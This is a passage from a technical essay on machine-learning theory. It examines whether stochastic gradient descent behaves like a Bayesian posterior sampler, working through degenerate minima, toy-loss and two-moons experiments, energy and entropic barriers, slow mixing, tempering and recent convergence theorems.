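*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* extends this picture to any non-negative loss that is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The paper divides the set of zero-loss parameters into strata, pieces on which λ and the multiplicity are constant. It proves that the Langevin sampler's Dirichlet form, which encodes how the sampler moves, converges after rescaling on each stratum to the Dirichlet form of a process confined to that stratum. Within the region under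 study, this limiting process can leave its stratum only by reaching a more singular one, where the low-loss volume shrinks more slowly.

The loss x₁⁴x₂² shows such a transition. Its zero set is again the two axes, but λ is 1/2 on the x₁-axis and 1/4 on the x₂-axis. A process that starts on the x₁-axis moves along it until it hits the x₂-axis, then wanders along the x₂-axis forever. In general, the theorem suggests that a Langevin sampler moves through more and more singular strata and ends in the most singular one it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set.

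The theorem does not prove that the sampler converges to this limit, nor does it join the movements on successive strata into one continuous path. It does not cover ReLU networks, because their loss is not analytic. It also applies to the loss on a fixed dataset, whereas singular learning theory derives its results from the population loss as n grows.

The main gap for plain SGD is that the proof relies on isotropic noise. The paper calls noise proportional to the Hessian an interesting case that its methods do not immediately cover. Barbieri and colleagues observe that almost nothing is known about the equations for SGD's probability density when the loss is non-convex. One can at least work out what plain SGD does on a²b².

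### Plain SGD on the same loss

Suppose the model predicts abx, and the inputs x and labels y are independent standard normal numbers. The loss is then ½a²b² plus a constant, so it is lowest wherever ab = 0. Every minibatch gradient is a random number g times the vector (b, a), so at the point (a, 0) the noise acts only on b. Its per-example variance is a², which equals the curvature in that direction, so this is the case C = H.

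According to the earlier equation for the spread, the variance of b is η/(2B) for every value of a. The jitter in b adds ½a² × η/(2B) to the average loss. This added loss is smaller near the crossing, so the gradient moves a towards the crossing by η²a/(2B) per step on average. The law of balance also predicts movement towards the crossing, because SGD shrinks a² − b² and the crossing is the only point on the axes where |a| = |b|.

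So SGD does move toward the crossing here, but its pull is proportional to a and weakens as SGD gets closer, while the Langevin sampler's pull grows as 1/a. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, SGD takes about 280,000 steps to halve its distance to the crossing. In the long run it keeps moving closer, whereas a posterior sampler would leave much of its probability spread along the valleys.

The pull depends on label noise. If every label were exactly zero, g would vanish on both axes, and SGD would stop wherever it first reached an axis.

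### Experiments on toy losses

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024), a forum post by Guillaume Corlouer and a co-author, reports simulations of this kind. Their models predict Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights. The labels are pure noise, so the loss is Q² up to constants. The table lists the four losses they studied, with λ in the usual convention, which gives half the post's values.

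| Loss | Less singular minima | Most singular minimum | Where SGD went |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, λ = 1/2 | w = w₀, λ = 1/4 | To w₀, if η was large enough |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | w = −w₀, λ = 1/4 | w = w₀, λ = 1/6 | To the minimum whose basin it started in |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/2 | origin, λ = 1/3 | Slowly toward the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/4 | origin, λ = 1/4, m = 2 | Onto the line, where it stuck |

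The noise explains the difference between the last two rows. In these models every minibatch gradient is a random number times ∇Q. At a minimum with Q = 0, the noise covariance and the Hessian are both proportional to ∇Q∇Qᵀ, so SGD has no noise in a degenerate direction. In the third row ∇Q has a component across the line, so noise pushes the weights off the line. The loss there slopes down toward the origin, and the weights zigzag inward. In the fourth row ∇Q is zero everywhere on the line, so the noise and the gradient both vanish and SGD stops, although no barrier separates it from the origin.

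In the third row, the 1,000 runs had moved toward the origin, which the posterior favours, but had not reached it after 5,000 steps, and their distribution along the line did not match the posterior. The average pull toward the origin was too weak to bring them there in that time. By a rough calculation with η = 0.01 and B = 20, the pull at w₂ = 1 is η²/B, or 0.000005 per step, so 5,000 steps cover a distance of about 0.025. Corlouer and his co-author conjecture that the two distributions agree after infinite time.

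In the fourth row, the SGD runs stayed spread along the line and did not favour the origin, while the posterior concentrated there. The post describes the origin as more degenerate than the line, but the two have the same λ and differ only in multiplicity. The posterior therefore concentrates at the origin slowly, at a logarithmic rate, as it does for a²b².

In the first row, almost all of the 10,000 runs ended at the degenerate minimum within 500 steps, although about a third had started in the basin of the sharp one. This seems to fit the posterior, but the runs may have left the sharp minimum because it was unstable. The stability limit for η times the curvature is 2. With w₀ = 1.8 and η = 0.01, the value at the sharp minimum is 1.7 for the minibatch loss that the post defines, and 3.4 for the gradient it prints, which is twice the gradient of that loss. Instability would also explain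 why the learning rate and the sharpness strongly affected the escapes while the batch size hardly did.

A minimum with zero curvature cannot become unstable in this way. In the second row, no run that started near the less singular minimum left it. More runs ended at the more singular minimum because its basin was wider and more of them had started there. Anyone looking only at the endpoints might mistake this for a posterior preference.

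Gradient descent approaches a degenerate minimum slowly even without noise. At η = 0.01, it is still 0.07 from the minimum of the loss ½w⁴ after 5,000 steps, and 0.2 from the minimum of ½w⁶. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* notes that the exact conditions under which the noise is proportional to the Hessian are unknown for networks whose output is non-linear in the data. The same mechanism may operate in large networks, but experiments with two weights cannot establish that it does.

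### A mixture model whose average looks Bayesian

The notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* also include a singular model. Delius drew 200 points from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means 0 and 0.3, both with variance 1. He fitted a model that gives weight 1 − a to a normal with mean 0 and weight a to a normal with mean b. If either a or b is zero, the model is a standard normal whatever the other parameter is, so these parameter values form the same cross as in the a²b² example.

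When b is small, the data mainly determine the product ab, which is the model's mean. The maximum-likelihood value of ab is 0.07, about one standard error for a mean of 200 points. The data are therefore consistent with ab = 0, and the posterior includes the cross.

Delius ran SGD for 300,000 steps with minibatches of 10 and η = 0.1, which gives T = 1 when C = H, and discarded the first 10,000 steps.

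| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0.485 | 0.144 |
| Mean of the SGD run | 0.308 | 0.200 |
| Posterior mean | 0.342 | 0.238 |

The Gaussian theory centres SGD's distribution on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is clearly wrong here. It also predicts a cloud stretched almost parallel to the a-axis, while the actual cloud is tilted by 57 degrees. The notes also report that the predicted variances are ten times too large, but this calculation omits a factor of η. With that factor restored, the predicted variances are 0.0004 and 0.0052, close to the measured 0.0005 and 0.0045.

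SGD's mean is 0.05 from the posterior mean, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.17 away. SGD's mean is probably this close by coincidence, rather than because SGD follows the posterior where the Gaussian theory fails. The loss depends mainly on ab, so the law of balance approximately applies. At this learning rate, it takes effect within about 1,000 steps, pulling the weights toward the balanced point a = b = 0.26, where ab = 0.07. SGD's mean lies between that point and the maximum-likelihood estimate.

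The shape of the cloud supports this explanation. At SGD's mean, the direction in which ab changes fastest is also at 57 degrees, so SGD fluctuates mostly across the ridge of good parameters, whereas the posterior is spread along it. Treating the likelihood as a Gaussian in ab gives a posterior standard deviation for a of about 0.26, compared with about 0.04 for SGD. At a lower learning rate, the pull toward balance would weaken relative to the slope of the loss, so SGD's mean should move back toward the maximum-likelihood estimate and away from the posterior mean.

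### Diffusion through a porous medium

Measurements on larger networks show that degeneracy changes during training and depends on the optimiser. Hoogland et al., in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, find distinct periods of change in the local learning coefficient that coincide with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, find that SGD reaches more degenerate solutions than natural gradient descent (NGD). There is a better case for NGD than for SGD as a sampler of a posterior near a minimum, so a stronger preference for degenerate solutions is not by itself a sign of posterior sampling.

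Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer the most developed theory of how degeneracy could turn SGD into a tempered posterior sampler. They start from the distance between the weights and their starting point. Under Brownian motion, this distance grows as the square root of time. In the networks they trained, it often grew faster than that at first and more slowly later. The late stage resembles water seeping through clay, where dead ends and bottlenecks slow the spread.

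The theory describes the medium with two dimensions. One is λ. The other is the spectral dimension d_s, which measures how quickly SGD spreads through the low-loss volume: by time t, the volume it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media combines them into a law for the distance travelled,

R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)).

The weights' motion is Brownian when d_s = λ and slower when d_s is smaller than λ. For a language model with 15 million weights, the reported values are λ = 76.1 and d_s = 48.3, so the distance the weights move grows as training time to the power 0.32. Training 100 times as long then moves them about 4.3 times as far, compared with 10 times for Brownian motion.

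Next they choose a length scale ξ over which to average out the small-scale roughness of the loss. Crossing a distance ξ takes a time proportional to ξ^(2λ/d_s). Dividing ξ² by this time gives the effective diffusion coefficient,

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

To describe slow diffusion, they use an equation in which the rate of change of the probability density depends on its whole history. In a steady state nothing changes, so the history drops out. If D_ξ is roughly constant across a region, and a steady state exists there, its density is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D_ξ), with a friction constant set to 1. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and temperature

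T = nD_ξ.

The temperature depends on λ and d_s, so it varies between regions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this as a correction for reachability. In their view, SGD concentrates more heavily in some regions than the posterior does because it cannot reasonably reach others.

Several steps in this derivation are doubtful. The relation from physics needs a mass dimension, which describes how available volume grows with distance, whereas λ describes how volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls. The two can be very different. For example, on a plane where every point has the same loss, the mass dimension is 2 and λ is 0.

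The theory also replaces the noise covariance with a single number. The proof for this step assumes that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, and takes the limit of large batch size or small learning rate. All the noise shrinks toward zero in this limit, so its absolute difference from isotropic noise shrinks too. But the ratios of the noise between directions do not change, and the match with the posterior's shape depends on those ratios.

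The evidence for the diffusion law also doesn't test whether λ sets the exponent. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s from the displacement curve itself, by multiplying its fitted exponent by 2λ, so a good fit shows only that displacement follows a power law. In fifty networks that differed only in their random starting weights, λ stayed between 18 and 24, but the fitted d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5.

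### The two-moons experiment

To test the steady state itself, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 networks to separate the two interlocking crescents of the two-moons dataset. The dataset had 512 points, and each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They trained for 200 passes through the data with minibatches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, and discarded the runs that did not converge.

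The remaining solutions tended to have low λ, as the theory predicts. Hennick and De Baerdemacker then grouped solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of posterior samples from SGLD. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. They corrected the SGD shares with the theory's temperature, using ξ = 0.5, and measured how far the corrected shares were from the SGLD shares.

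| Measure of distance | SGLD against corrected SGD |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.009 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.002 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.003 |

All three distances are very small, but the test is weak. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking which values brought the theoretical SGD distribution close to the observed one. The table reports how well the same relation holds in the other direction on the same runs. A better test would fix ξ on one set of networks and apply it to another. The table also omits the distances before the correction, so it does not show how much the correction helped.

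The SGLD reference has a more serious problem. Its runs started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, because the posterior was expected to concentrate there. Each run took 1,000 samples, 10 steps apart, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Over a run, the injected noise alone would move a weight by about 0.02 to 0.3, depending on the step-size convention. If the runs could not cross between clusters, the SGLD shares partly reflect where the runs started.

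The theory is also local, deriving a steady state only within a region where D_ξ is constant. It does not predict how probability divides between regions with different values of λ, but the experiment needs such a prediction because it compares shares between clusters. The networks also may not have reached a steady state after 800 training steps from random starting points. Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave the time needed to reach one to future work.

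Finally, the fitted ξ makes it hard to read T as a real temperature. With ξ = 0.5 and d_s no larger than λ, D_ξ is at least 1, so T is at least 512. The isotropic formula gives about 0.02 for these settings if the noise variance σ² is 1. At T = 512, raising the average loss by 0.1 lowers the density by only about 10%, which would hardly keep the weights near a minimum. At best, D_ξ is correct up to an unknown constant, which the paper allows by calling the formula a scaling law and not an exact relation. It might then predict which regions are hotter than others, but not the temperature of any of them.

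## Slow mixing and how a sampler gets stuck in one phase

Even if SGD's stationary distribution is a tempered posterior, a trained network is a draw from it only if the run has had time to reach it (premise 4). SGD moves the weights in small steps, so to get from one phase to another it has to pass through the weights in between.

The crossing can be slow because of an energy barrier, which is a region of high loss between the phases. It can also be slow because of an entropic barrier, where the region leading into the other phase is so small that the sampler rarely finds it, even if the loss never rises along the way. Raising the sampler's temperature helps greatly with an energy barrier but hardly helps with an entropic one.

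### Energy barriers

To leave a well, a Langevin sampler needs a run of random kicks that together carry it up a climb of height ΔL against the gradient. The density at the top of the climb is lower than at the bottom by a factor of exp(−nΔL/T), so the sampler is seldom there, and the wait is correspondingly long. For a single weight, the Kramers-Arrhenius law gives the average wait in steps as

2π/(η√(h₀h₁)) × exp(nΔL/T),

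where h₀ is the curvature at the bottom and h₁ is the size of the negative curvature at the top. It holds when the exponent is well above 1. The table uses n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and curvatures of 1.

| Height of the barrier | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔL = 0.001 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 14 million | 93,000 |
| ΔL = 0.002 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 14 million |

At T = 1, the sampler takes about 300 billion steps to cross a barrier of 0.002 in average loss, a difference that would be hard to see on most plots of a training run. Halving the temperature squares the exponential factor in this time, which is why samplers get stuck at low temperatures.

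With many weights, the factor in front of the exponential also depends on how wide the well is relative to the pass out of it, so even the law for energy barriers has an entropic part. Each direction in which the pass is half as wide as the well doubles the wait, and a hundred such directions multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰.

For SGD with isotropic noise, n/T equals 2B/(ησ²), so the wait to cross a barrier grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. The earlier estimate for a language model with a billion weights gave an average temperature of 0.000002 under plain SGD. At that temperature, n/T is about 10¹⁶, so even a barrier of 10⁻¹⁴ in average loss would make the exponent about 100.

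Real minibatch noise is not isotropic, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that the Arrhenius law breaks down when the noise depends on the loss. They cite a result by Mori and colleagues in which the escape rate depends on the difference in log loss instead of the difference in loss. One can see why with a single weight. Under squared error, the variance of the gradient near a minimum is roughly 2hL, so the noise strength D is ηhL/B. Dividing the slope of the loss by D and integrating gives a wait proportional to

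(loss at the top / loss at the bottom)^(B/(ηh)).

If B/(ηh) is 10, a climb in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the wait by 1,024, while an equal climb from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies it by only 2.6. The wait is a power of the loss ratio, and Huang and Deng describe its dependence on the learning rate as a power law too. In this version, however, the learning rate is in the exponent, so the wait is exponential in 1/η, and halving the learning rate turns the factor of 1,024 into about a million.

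SGD can therefore settle near the minimum of its basin long before it is likely to leave. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a single weight whose noise has finite variance and doesn't depend on the weight's value. If the number of steps grows faster than 1/η but slower than 1/η² as the learning rate η shrinks, the run ends at the minimum of the basin it started in, as long as it started away from the basin's edge. At η = 0.001, this range runs from 1,000 to 1 million steps, which covers a lot of practical training.

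They also show that SGD can linger near a critical point that is not a minimum. In a rough calculation with η = 0.0001 and noise of variance 1, SGD needs around 50,000 steps to get away if it starts exactly on a quadratic maximum with curvature of size 1, and around a million if it starts on the flatter maximum of −w⁴/4. There is no barrier in either case, and SGD leaves once its slow random drift carries it to where the loss is steeper.

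Large networks may have few energy barriers. Huang and Deng review experiments that found curved paths of nearly zero loss between separately trained networks. They also cite a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations, the weights with loss below any given level form one connected set, so no energy barrier separates two solutions. But a low-loss path may be extremely narrow, and a sampler that moves at random still has to find it.

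### A small ball in 20 dimensions

Suppose the loss is flat over a ball of radius 1 in 20 dimensions, except inside a smaller ball of radius r = 0.1 at its centre, where it is lower by ΔL. The prior is uniform. The small ball takes up 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ of the volume. To hold half the probability it must make up for this with a density 10²⁰ times higher, which requires

nΔL/T = 20 log 10 ≈ 46.

With n = 10,000 and T = 1, a loss advantage of 0.0046 is enough.

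Outside the small ball there is no gradient, so a Langevin sampler wanders at random until it happens to touch the edge. Solving the diffusion equation for the average time this takes gives, for small r in d dimensions, about

n/(ηT) × r^(−(d−2))/(d(d−2)) steps.

The exponent is d − 2 rather than d because a random walk takes time proportional to r² to move a distance r. The walk has about r^(−d) regions the size of the ball to search, and each takes time of order r². Here the second factor is 10¹⁸/360, and at η = 0.01 the search takes about 3 × 10²¹ steps, or roughly 90,000 years at a billion steps per second.

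The temperature appears in this formula only through the factor 1/T. Doubling the temperature makes the sampler diffuse twice as fast and reach the ball in half the time. But the density inside the ball is then only 10¹⁰ times the density outside, so the ball's share of the probability falls from a half to 10⁻¹⁰.

### Entry times, exit times and occupancy

Langevin dynamics satisfies detailed balance: in the stationary state, it moves from any region A to any region B as often as it moves back. For a narrow and a broad phase this implies

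(average stay in narrow)/(average stay in broad) = (occupancy of narrow)/(occupancy of broad).

Any two of the search time, the exit time and the ratio of occupancies therefore determine the third. For the small ball, the search time is the average stay in the broad phase, and multiplying it by the ratio of occupancies gives the exit time, which is how long the sampler stays in the ball. The table keeps nΔL = 46, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01.

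| Temperature | Steps to find the ball | Steps before leaving it | Ball's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 6 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10⁴¹ | almost 100% |
| T = 0.9 | 3 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²³ | 99.4% |
| T = 1 | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 50% |
| T = 2 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| T = 4 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 700,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The time the sampler needs to find the ball barely changes over this range, while the time it spends inside changes by a factor of about 10³⁶. The narrow phase's higher occupancy therefore comes almost entirely from longer stays.

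With only two phases, the relation between stays and occupancies requires only a stationary distribution, because every entry into one phase is an exit from the other. With three or more, detailed balance also matters. Huang and Deng emphasise that SGD can violate detailed balance and have persistent currents of probability. SGD might then go from A to B to C and back to A more often than in reverse, and we could no longer infer the relative occupancy of two phases from the transitions between them.

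### Three ways to look stuck

A training run that stays in the broad phase for a million steps may be stuck, or it may be sampling correctly.

At T = 4, staying in the broad phase is correct, and more training would not change the result, because the small ball holds only 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability. The simplest check is to restart the sampler inside the ball. It leaves after about 700,000 steps and does not come back.

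At T = 0.9 the ball holds 99.4% of the probability, yet a run that starts outside it stays outside. This is true metastability, because the sampler has equilibrated within the broad phase even though the narrow phase has the lower free energy. It can happen when the temperature falls or the dataset grows during a run, which shifts probability to the narrow phase after the sampler has settled in the broad one. At this temperature, a run restarted from inside the ball stays there.

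Such a restart is not conclusive, however. At T = 2, a run that starts inside the ball also stays there for 10¹¹ steps, even though the ball holds almost none of the probability. When a sampler stays wherever it starts, restarts show only that both exit times are longer than the run. To find out which phase is favoured, one has to compare their free energies using the local measurements described earlier. These require the sampler to equilibrate within each phase, but not to cross between them.

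A cold sampler behind a high-loss barrier also stays where it starts. The phase on the other side may be just as broad, and its probability may be higher or lower. One can test for such a barrier by varying T and timing the crossings. If nΔL is 30, going from T = 1 to T = 2 shortens the wait by a factor of e¹⁵, about 3 million, whereas the same change only halves the time needed to find the small ball. For an energy barrier, the logarithm of the waiting time plotted against 1/T is nearly a straight line with slope nΔL.

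| Situation | Restart in the other phase | Compare free energies | Raise T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot sampler, correctly in the broad phase | Leaves, if the run is long enough | Broad phase is lower | Stays in the broad phase |
| Broad phase, although the narrow one has more mass | Stays | Narrow phase is lower | Search speeds up only in proportion to T |
| Cold sampler behind a high-loss barrier | Stays | Either may be lower | Crossings become far more frequent |

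The usual way to vary T in SGD is to change the learning rate. That also changes how far the weights move per step, so one should count time in units of 1/η. If the noise depends on position, changing the learning rate can alter the relative occupancies in ways that no single temperature describes, as in the earlier example of two wells with different noise.

### Getting stuck on a slope

In the small-ball example, nothing outside the ball guides the sampler toward it. But Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, show that a sampler can get stuck even when the likelihood has a single peak and rises all the way to the target.

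They illustrate this with an averaged version of the spiked tensor model, in which the unknown is a direction in d dimensions. Let m be the cosine of the angle between the sampler's current direction and the true one. At the signal strength they plot, the log-likelihood is 1.05 × d × m³, so it increases steadily toward the true direction. The volume of directions with a given m shrinks roughly as (1 − m²)^(d/2), because in high dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the true one. For d = 1,000, the two effects add up as follows, relative to m = 0:

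| | m | Log-likelihood | Log volume | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.37 | 52 | −72 | −20 |
| Target | 0.76 | 470 | −440 | 30 |

The target has about e³⁰, or 10¹³, times as much probability as the starting region, but the region between them has only e⁻²⁰ times as much as the starting region. In a random starting direction, the magnitude of m is about 0.03. If m is positive, the likelihood pushes it up with a force of about 3, while volume pushes it down with a force of about 32 in the same units. So the sampler moves back toward the equator, even though every step away from the target lowers the likelihood.

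The proof that this traps the sampler uses a bottleneck argument. Draw the starting point from the posterior restricted to the starting region. At any later step, the probability of being in the bottleneck is at most its posterior mass divided by the mass of the starting region. Adding this up over t steps bounds the chance that the sampler has entered the bottleneck by then. If its steps are too short to jump over, reaching the target takes at least about

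(mass of the starting region)/(mass of the bottleneck)

steps. In the example that is hundreds of millions of steps or more, and the number grows exponentially with d.

The argument applies to any process, including SGD, that has the target distribution as its stationary distribution and takes short enough steps, even without detailed balance. The premises are therefore in some tension, because the more closely SGD's stationary distribution matches the posterior, the more surely a bottleneck in the posterior is also a bottleneck for SGD.

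Bandeira and colleagues prove similar lower bounds for posteriors in non-linear regression with Gaussian process priors. The bounds cover common samplers, including Langevin dynamics with an accept-or-reject step. However, they construct their examples and start the sampler from the worst point, which statisticians call a cold start. The theorems show that a sampler can mix slowly in high dimensions even when the posterior has a single peak, but not that the posterior of a typical neural network has such a bottleneck. A good initial guess can avoid the problem, which cannot arise if the log of the posterior density is concave.

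A problem that traps a local sampler may still be easy for another method. In the full spiked tensor model of order 3 in d dimensions, the minimum signal strength that any efficient algorithm needs is conjectured to grow as d^(1/4), while local methods are thought to need d^(1/2). With 10,000 dimensions, these are 10 and 100 if we ignore constants. At signal strengths between the two, some algorithm may find the answer quickly while gradient methods remain near their starting point.

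### Fast within a phase, slow between phases

Both time scales can be calculated exactly in spiked matrix models. The data are a large symmetric matrix of random noise plus a "spike" built from a hidden direction v, and the task is to recover v. In *Mixing Times of Langevin Dynamics for Spiked Matrix Models* (Gheissari, Grant and Yu, 2026), a Langevin sampler moves over a sphere in d dimensions and favours directions that fit the matrix well. Opposite directions x and −x fit equally well, so below a critical temperature the sampler has two phases, one around each end of the best-fitting axis.

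Above the critical temperature, the sampler mixes from any start in a time proportional to log d, but its samples carry almost no information about v. Below it, equilibrating within one phase still takes a time proportional to log d, whereas crossing to the other takes a time exponential in d. Gheissari and colleagues calculate the exponent. If a is the critical temperature divided by the actual one, the crossing time for a strong signal is roughly

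exp(d × ½(a − 1 − log a)).

At half the critical temperature, the exponential factor is about 5 million for d = 100 and more than 10⁶⁶ for d = 1,000. The barrier is much lower close to the critical temperature. With a = 1.1 and d = 1,000, the factor is only about 10, so a crossing time that grows exponentially in d is not necessarily long at a given d.

The exponent is a difference in free energy, not loss. At a = 2, moving from a typical point in one phase to the equator between them raises energy divided by temperature by 0.5 per dimension. The equator's larger volume offsets 0.35 of this, leaving a barrier of 0.15 per dimension. At d = 100, someone who measured only the loss along the path would predict a crossing factor of e⁵⁰, but the correct value is about e¹⁵.

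The proof shows why such waits are exponential. Each time the sampler equilibrates within its phase, it has a tiny, fixed chance of being near the equator. Each equilibration is a nearly independent trial, so the expected number of trials is one divided by that chance.

*Mixing Times of Langevin Dynamics for Spiked Matrix Models* also proves that if the starting distribution is symmetric between the two phases, the sampler mixes in a time proportional to log d even below the critical temperature. In that time, half the runs go to each phase, which is the correct proportion, and each run equilibrates there without crossing the equator.

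A trained network, viewed as a single posterior draw, can therefore have the right distribution even if no run crosses a barrier. Neural networks have many symmetries of this kind. Relabelling the hidden units of a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer with 100 units gives up to 100! ≈ 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent copies of each solution. A standard random initialisation treats these copies equally, so failing to move between them doesn't distort the distribution of the draw. When phases compute different functions, no symmetry ensures that the initialisation divides the runs among them in the right proportions.

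### Why heating and cooling is not a general cure

An obvious remedy is tempering, which heats the sampler so that it can cross barriers, then cools it to collect samples. Cyclical MCMC, which was developed for deep learning, repeats this process on a schedule that takes little computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *On cyclical MCMC sampling* on a very simple target, an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at 5 and −5.

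When both had a standard deviation of 1, the method gave the first a weight of 0.497, close to the correct 0.5. When the standard deviation of the second was reduced to 0.1, the estimate rose to 0.87. Each run had 1,000 cycles of 5,000 steps, so a shortage of samples probably doesn't explain the rise.

The problem is that heating shifts probability from the narrow peak to the broad one, as with the two wells in 100 dimensions. If the peaks are well separated and the narrow one is c times as wide as the broad one, the ratio of the narrow peak's mass to the broad peak's at temperature T is c^(1 − 1/T). With c = 0.1, this ratio is 1 at T = 1, 0.32 at T = 2, and close to 0.1 at very high temperatures. The sampler crosses easily only while it is hot, when most of the probability is in the broad peak. As it cools, probability should flow back to the narrow peak, but the crossings stop too early.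 The estimate of 0.87 is about the share this formula gives the broad peak at T = 6, as if the split between the peaks had frozen at that temperature.

In 20 dimensions the ratio is c^(20(1 − 1/T)), which is 10⁻¹⁰ for c = 0.1 and T = 2, the same as for the small ball. At a temperature high enough for the sampler to move freely, it no longer favors the narrow phase.

Wang and colleagues prove that cyclical MCMC converges if the sampler mixes quickly at every temperature and the cycles are long enough. In the more realistic case, where the sampler finds a mode while hot and then stays in it, they prove that the samples are distributed correctly around each mode but may give the modes the wrong weights. Each mode's weight in the samples is the probability that the sampler was near that mode when cooling trapped it. The theorems assume a sampler that is exact at each temperature, so minibatch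 noise would add further errors.

More careful versions, such as parallel tempering, include accept-or-reject steps that make the final weights correct in the long run. But they mix just as poorly when the peaks have unequal widths, so reaching the correct weights may take a very long time. Tempering works well when the obstacle is an energy barrier between phases of similar width, and Bandeira and colleagues mention numerical evidence that parallel tempering can outperform local samplers on some hard problems.

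### Results that promise faster convergence

Several theorems seem to contradict this picture. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) gives sharp estimates of how long SGD takes to reach a global minimum. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) conjectures that networks with normalisation layers reach equilibrium quickly, and *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) and *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) both prove that the training loss falls exponentially fast. These results differ in what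 converges. In the table, γ is the strength of weight decay.

| Result | What converges | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Weights, to a global minimum for the first time | Set by the costliest obstacles from the start | Large-deviation analysis of the noise |
| Li, Lyu and Arora | Distribution of the network's outputs | About 1/(ηγ) steps | Normalisation and weight decay; a conjecture |
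| Li and colleagues | Distribution of the weights within one basin | Somewhat more than 1/(ηγ) steps | Normalisation, smooth sets of minima, small ηγ |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Expected training loss, to a floor above zero | Exponential decay at a rate independent of T | Very wide networks, isotropic Langevin noise |
| Oberweis and Cayci | Expected training loss, to its minimum | Exponential decay | Weights stay near their start; noise vanishes at the minimum |

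Azizian and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the time SGD takes to reach the global minimum, but that time can still be long. In the earlier example of two wells with different noise, a run that starts in the worse well takes a time whose exponent is 6, and the exponent grows as the learning rate falls. SGD also may not stay at the global minimum after reaching it, and in this example it spends most of its time in the worse well.

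Large-deviation estimates can also miss entropic barriers, because a path across flat ground adds almost nothing to the estimate's exponent if SGD follows it slowly enough. For the small ball in 20 dimensions, the exponent would be zero even though the search takes 3 × 10²¹ steps.

The fast equilibrium conjecture is that the network's function settles in a time of 1/(ηγ), which is 20,000 steps when η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005. The standard bound for the weights is exponential in 1/√(ηγ), which is e¹⁴¹ for the same values, up to constants. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* bases the conjecture on experiments in which the functions settled within the conjectured time.

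Li and colleagues explain the gap between the two times by proving that the equilibrium is local. From almost any start, the weights soon settle into a stable distribution at the bottom of the basin where they began, then stay in that basin for an exponentially long time. They reach this equilibrium quickly because they don't have to visit the other basins. The theorem treats SGD in continuous time and assumes enough noise to move the weights in every direction along the set of minima.

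To check this, they trained a small convolutional network with 1,786 weights on 1,280 MNIST images, with 15 runs from each of two random starts. The runs lasted 800,000 steps, nearly 800 times 1/(ηγ). The distances between runs levelled off, but at a much higher value for runs from different starts than for runs from the same start. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 images gave the same pattern. The two groups had clearly not mixed in weight space. But two random starts will usually lead to hidden units in a different order, which puts the weights far apart even if the networks compute nearly the same function. The experiment didn't measure the distance between functions, so it doesn't show whether the functions had reached a common equilibrium. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because each basin has its own equilibrium and nothing guarantees that they all produce the same distribution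 of outputs.

Tsipory and colleagues deliberately avoid the question of mixing. The usual proofs for Langevin dynamics first show convergence to the Gibbs distribution, at a rate that typically worsens exponentially as the temperature falls. Their proof instead starts the weights from the Gaussian prior and uses an analogue of the second law of thermodynamics to limit how far the distribution of the weights can ever move from that prior. A sufficiently rare event under the prior therefore stays rare throughout training. One such event is that the network's gradients fail to distinguish between the training examples. As long as this doesn't happen, a high loss implies a large gradient, so the loss keeps falling until it reaches a floor set by the noise.

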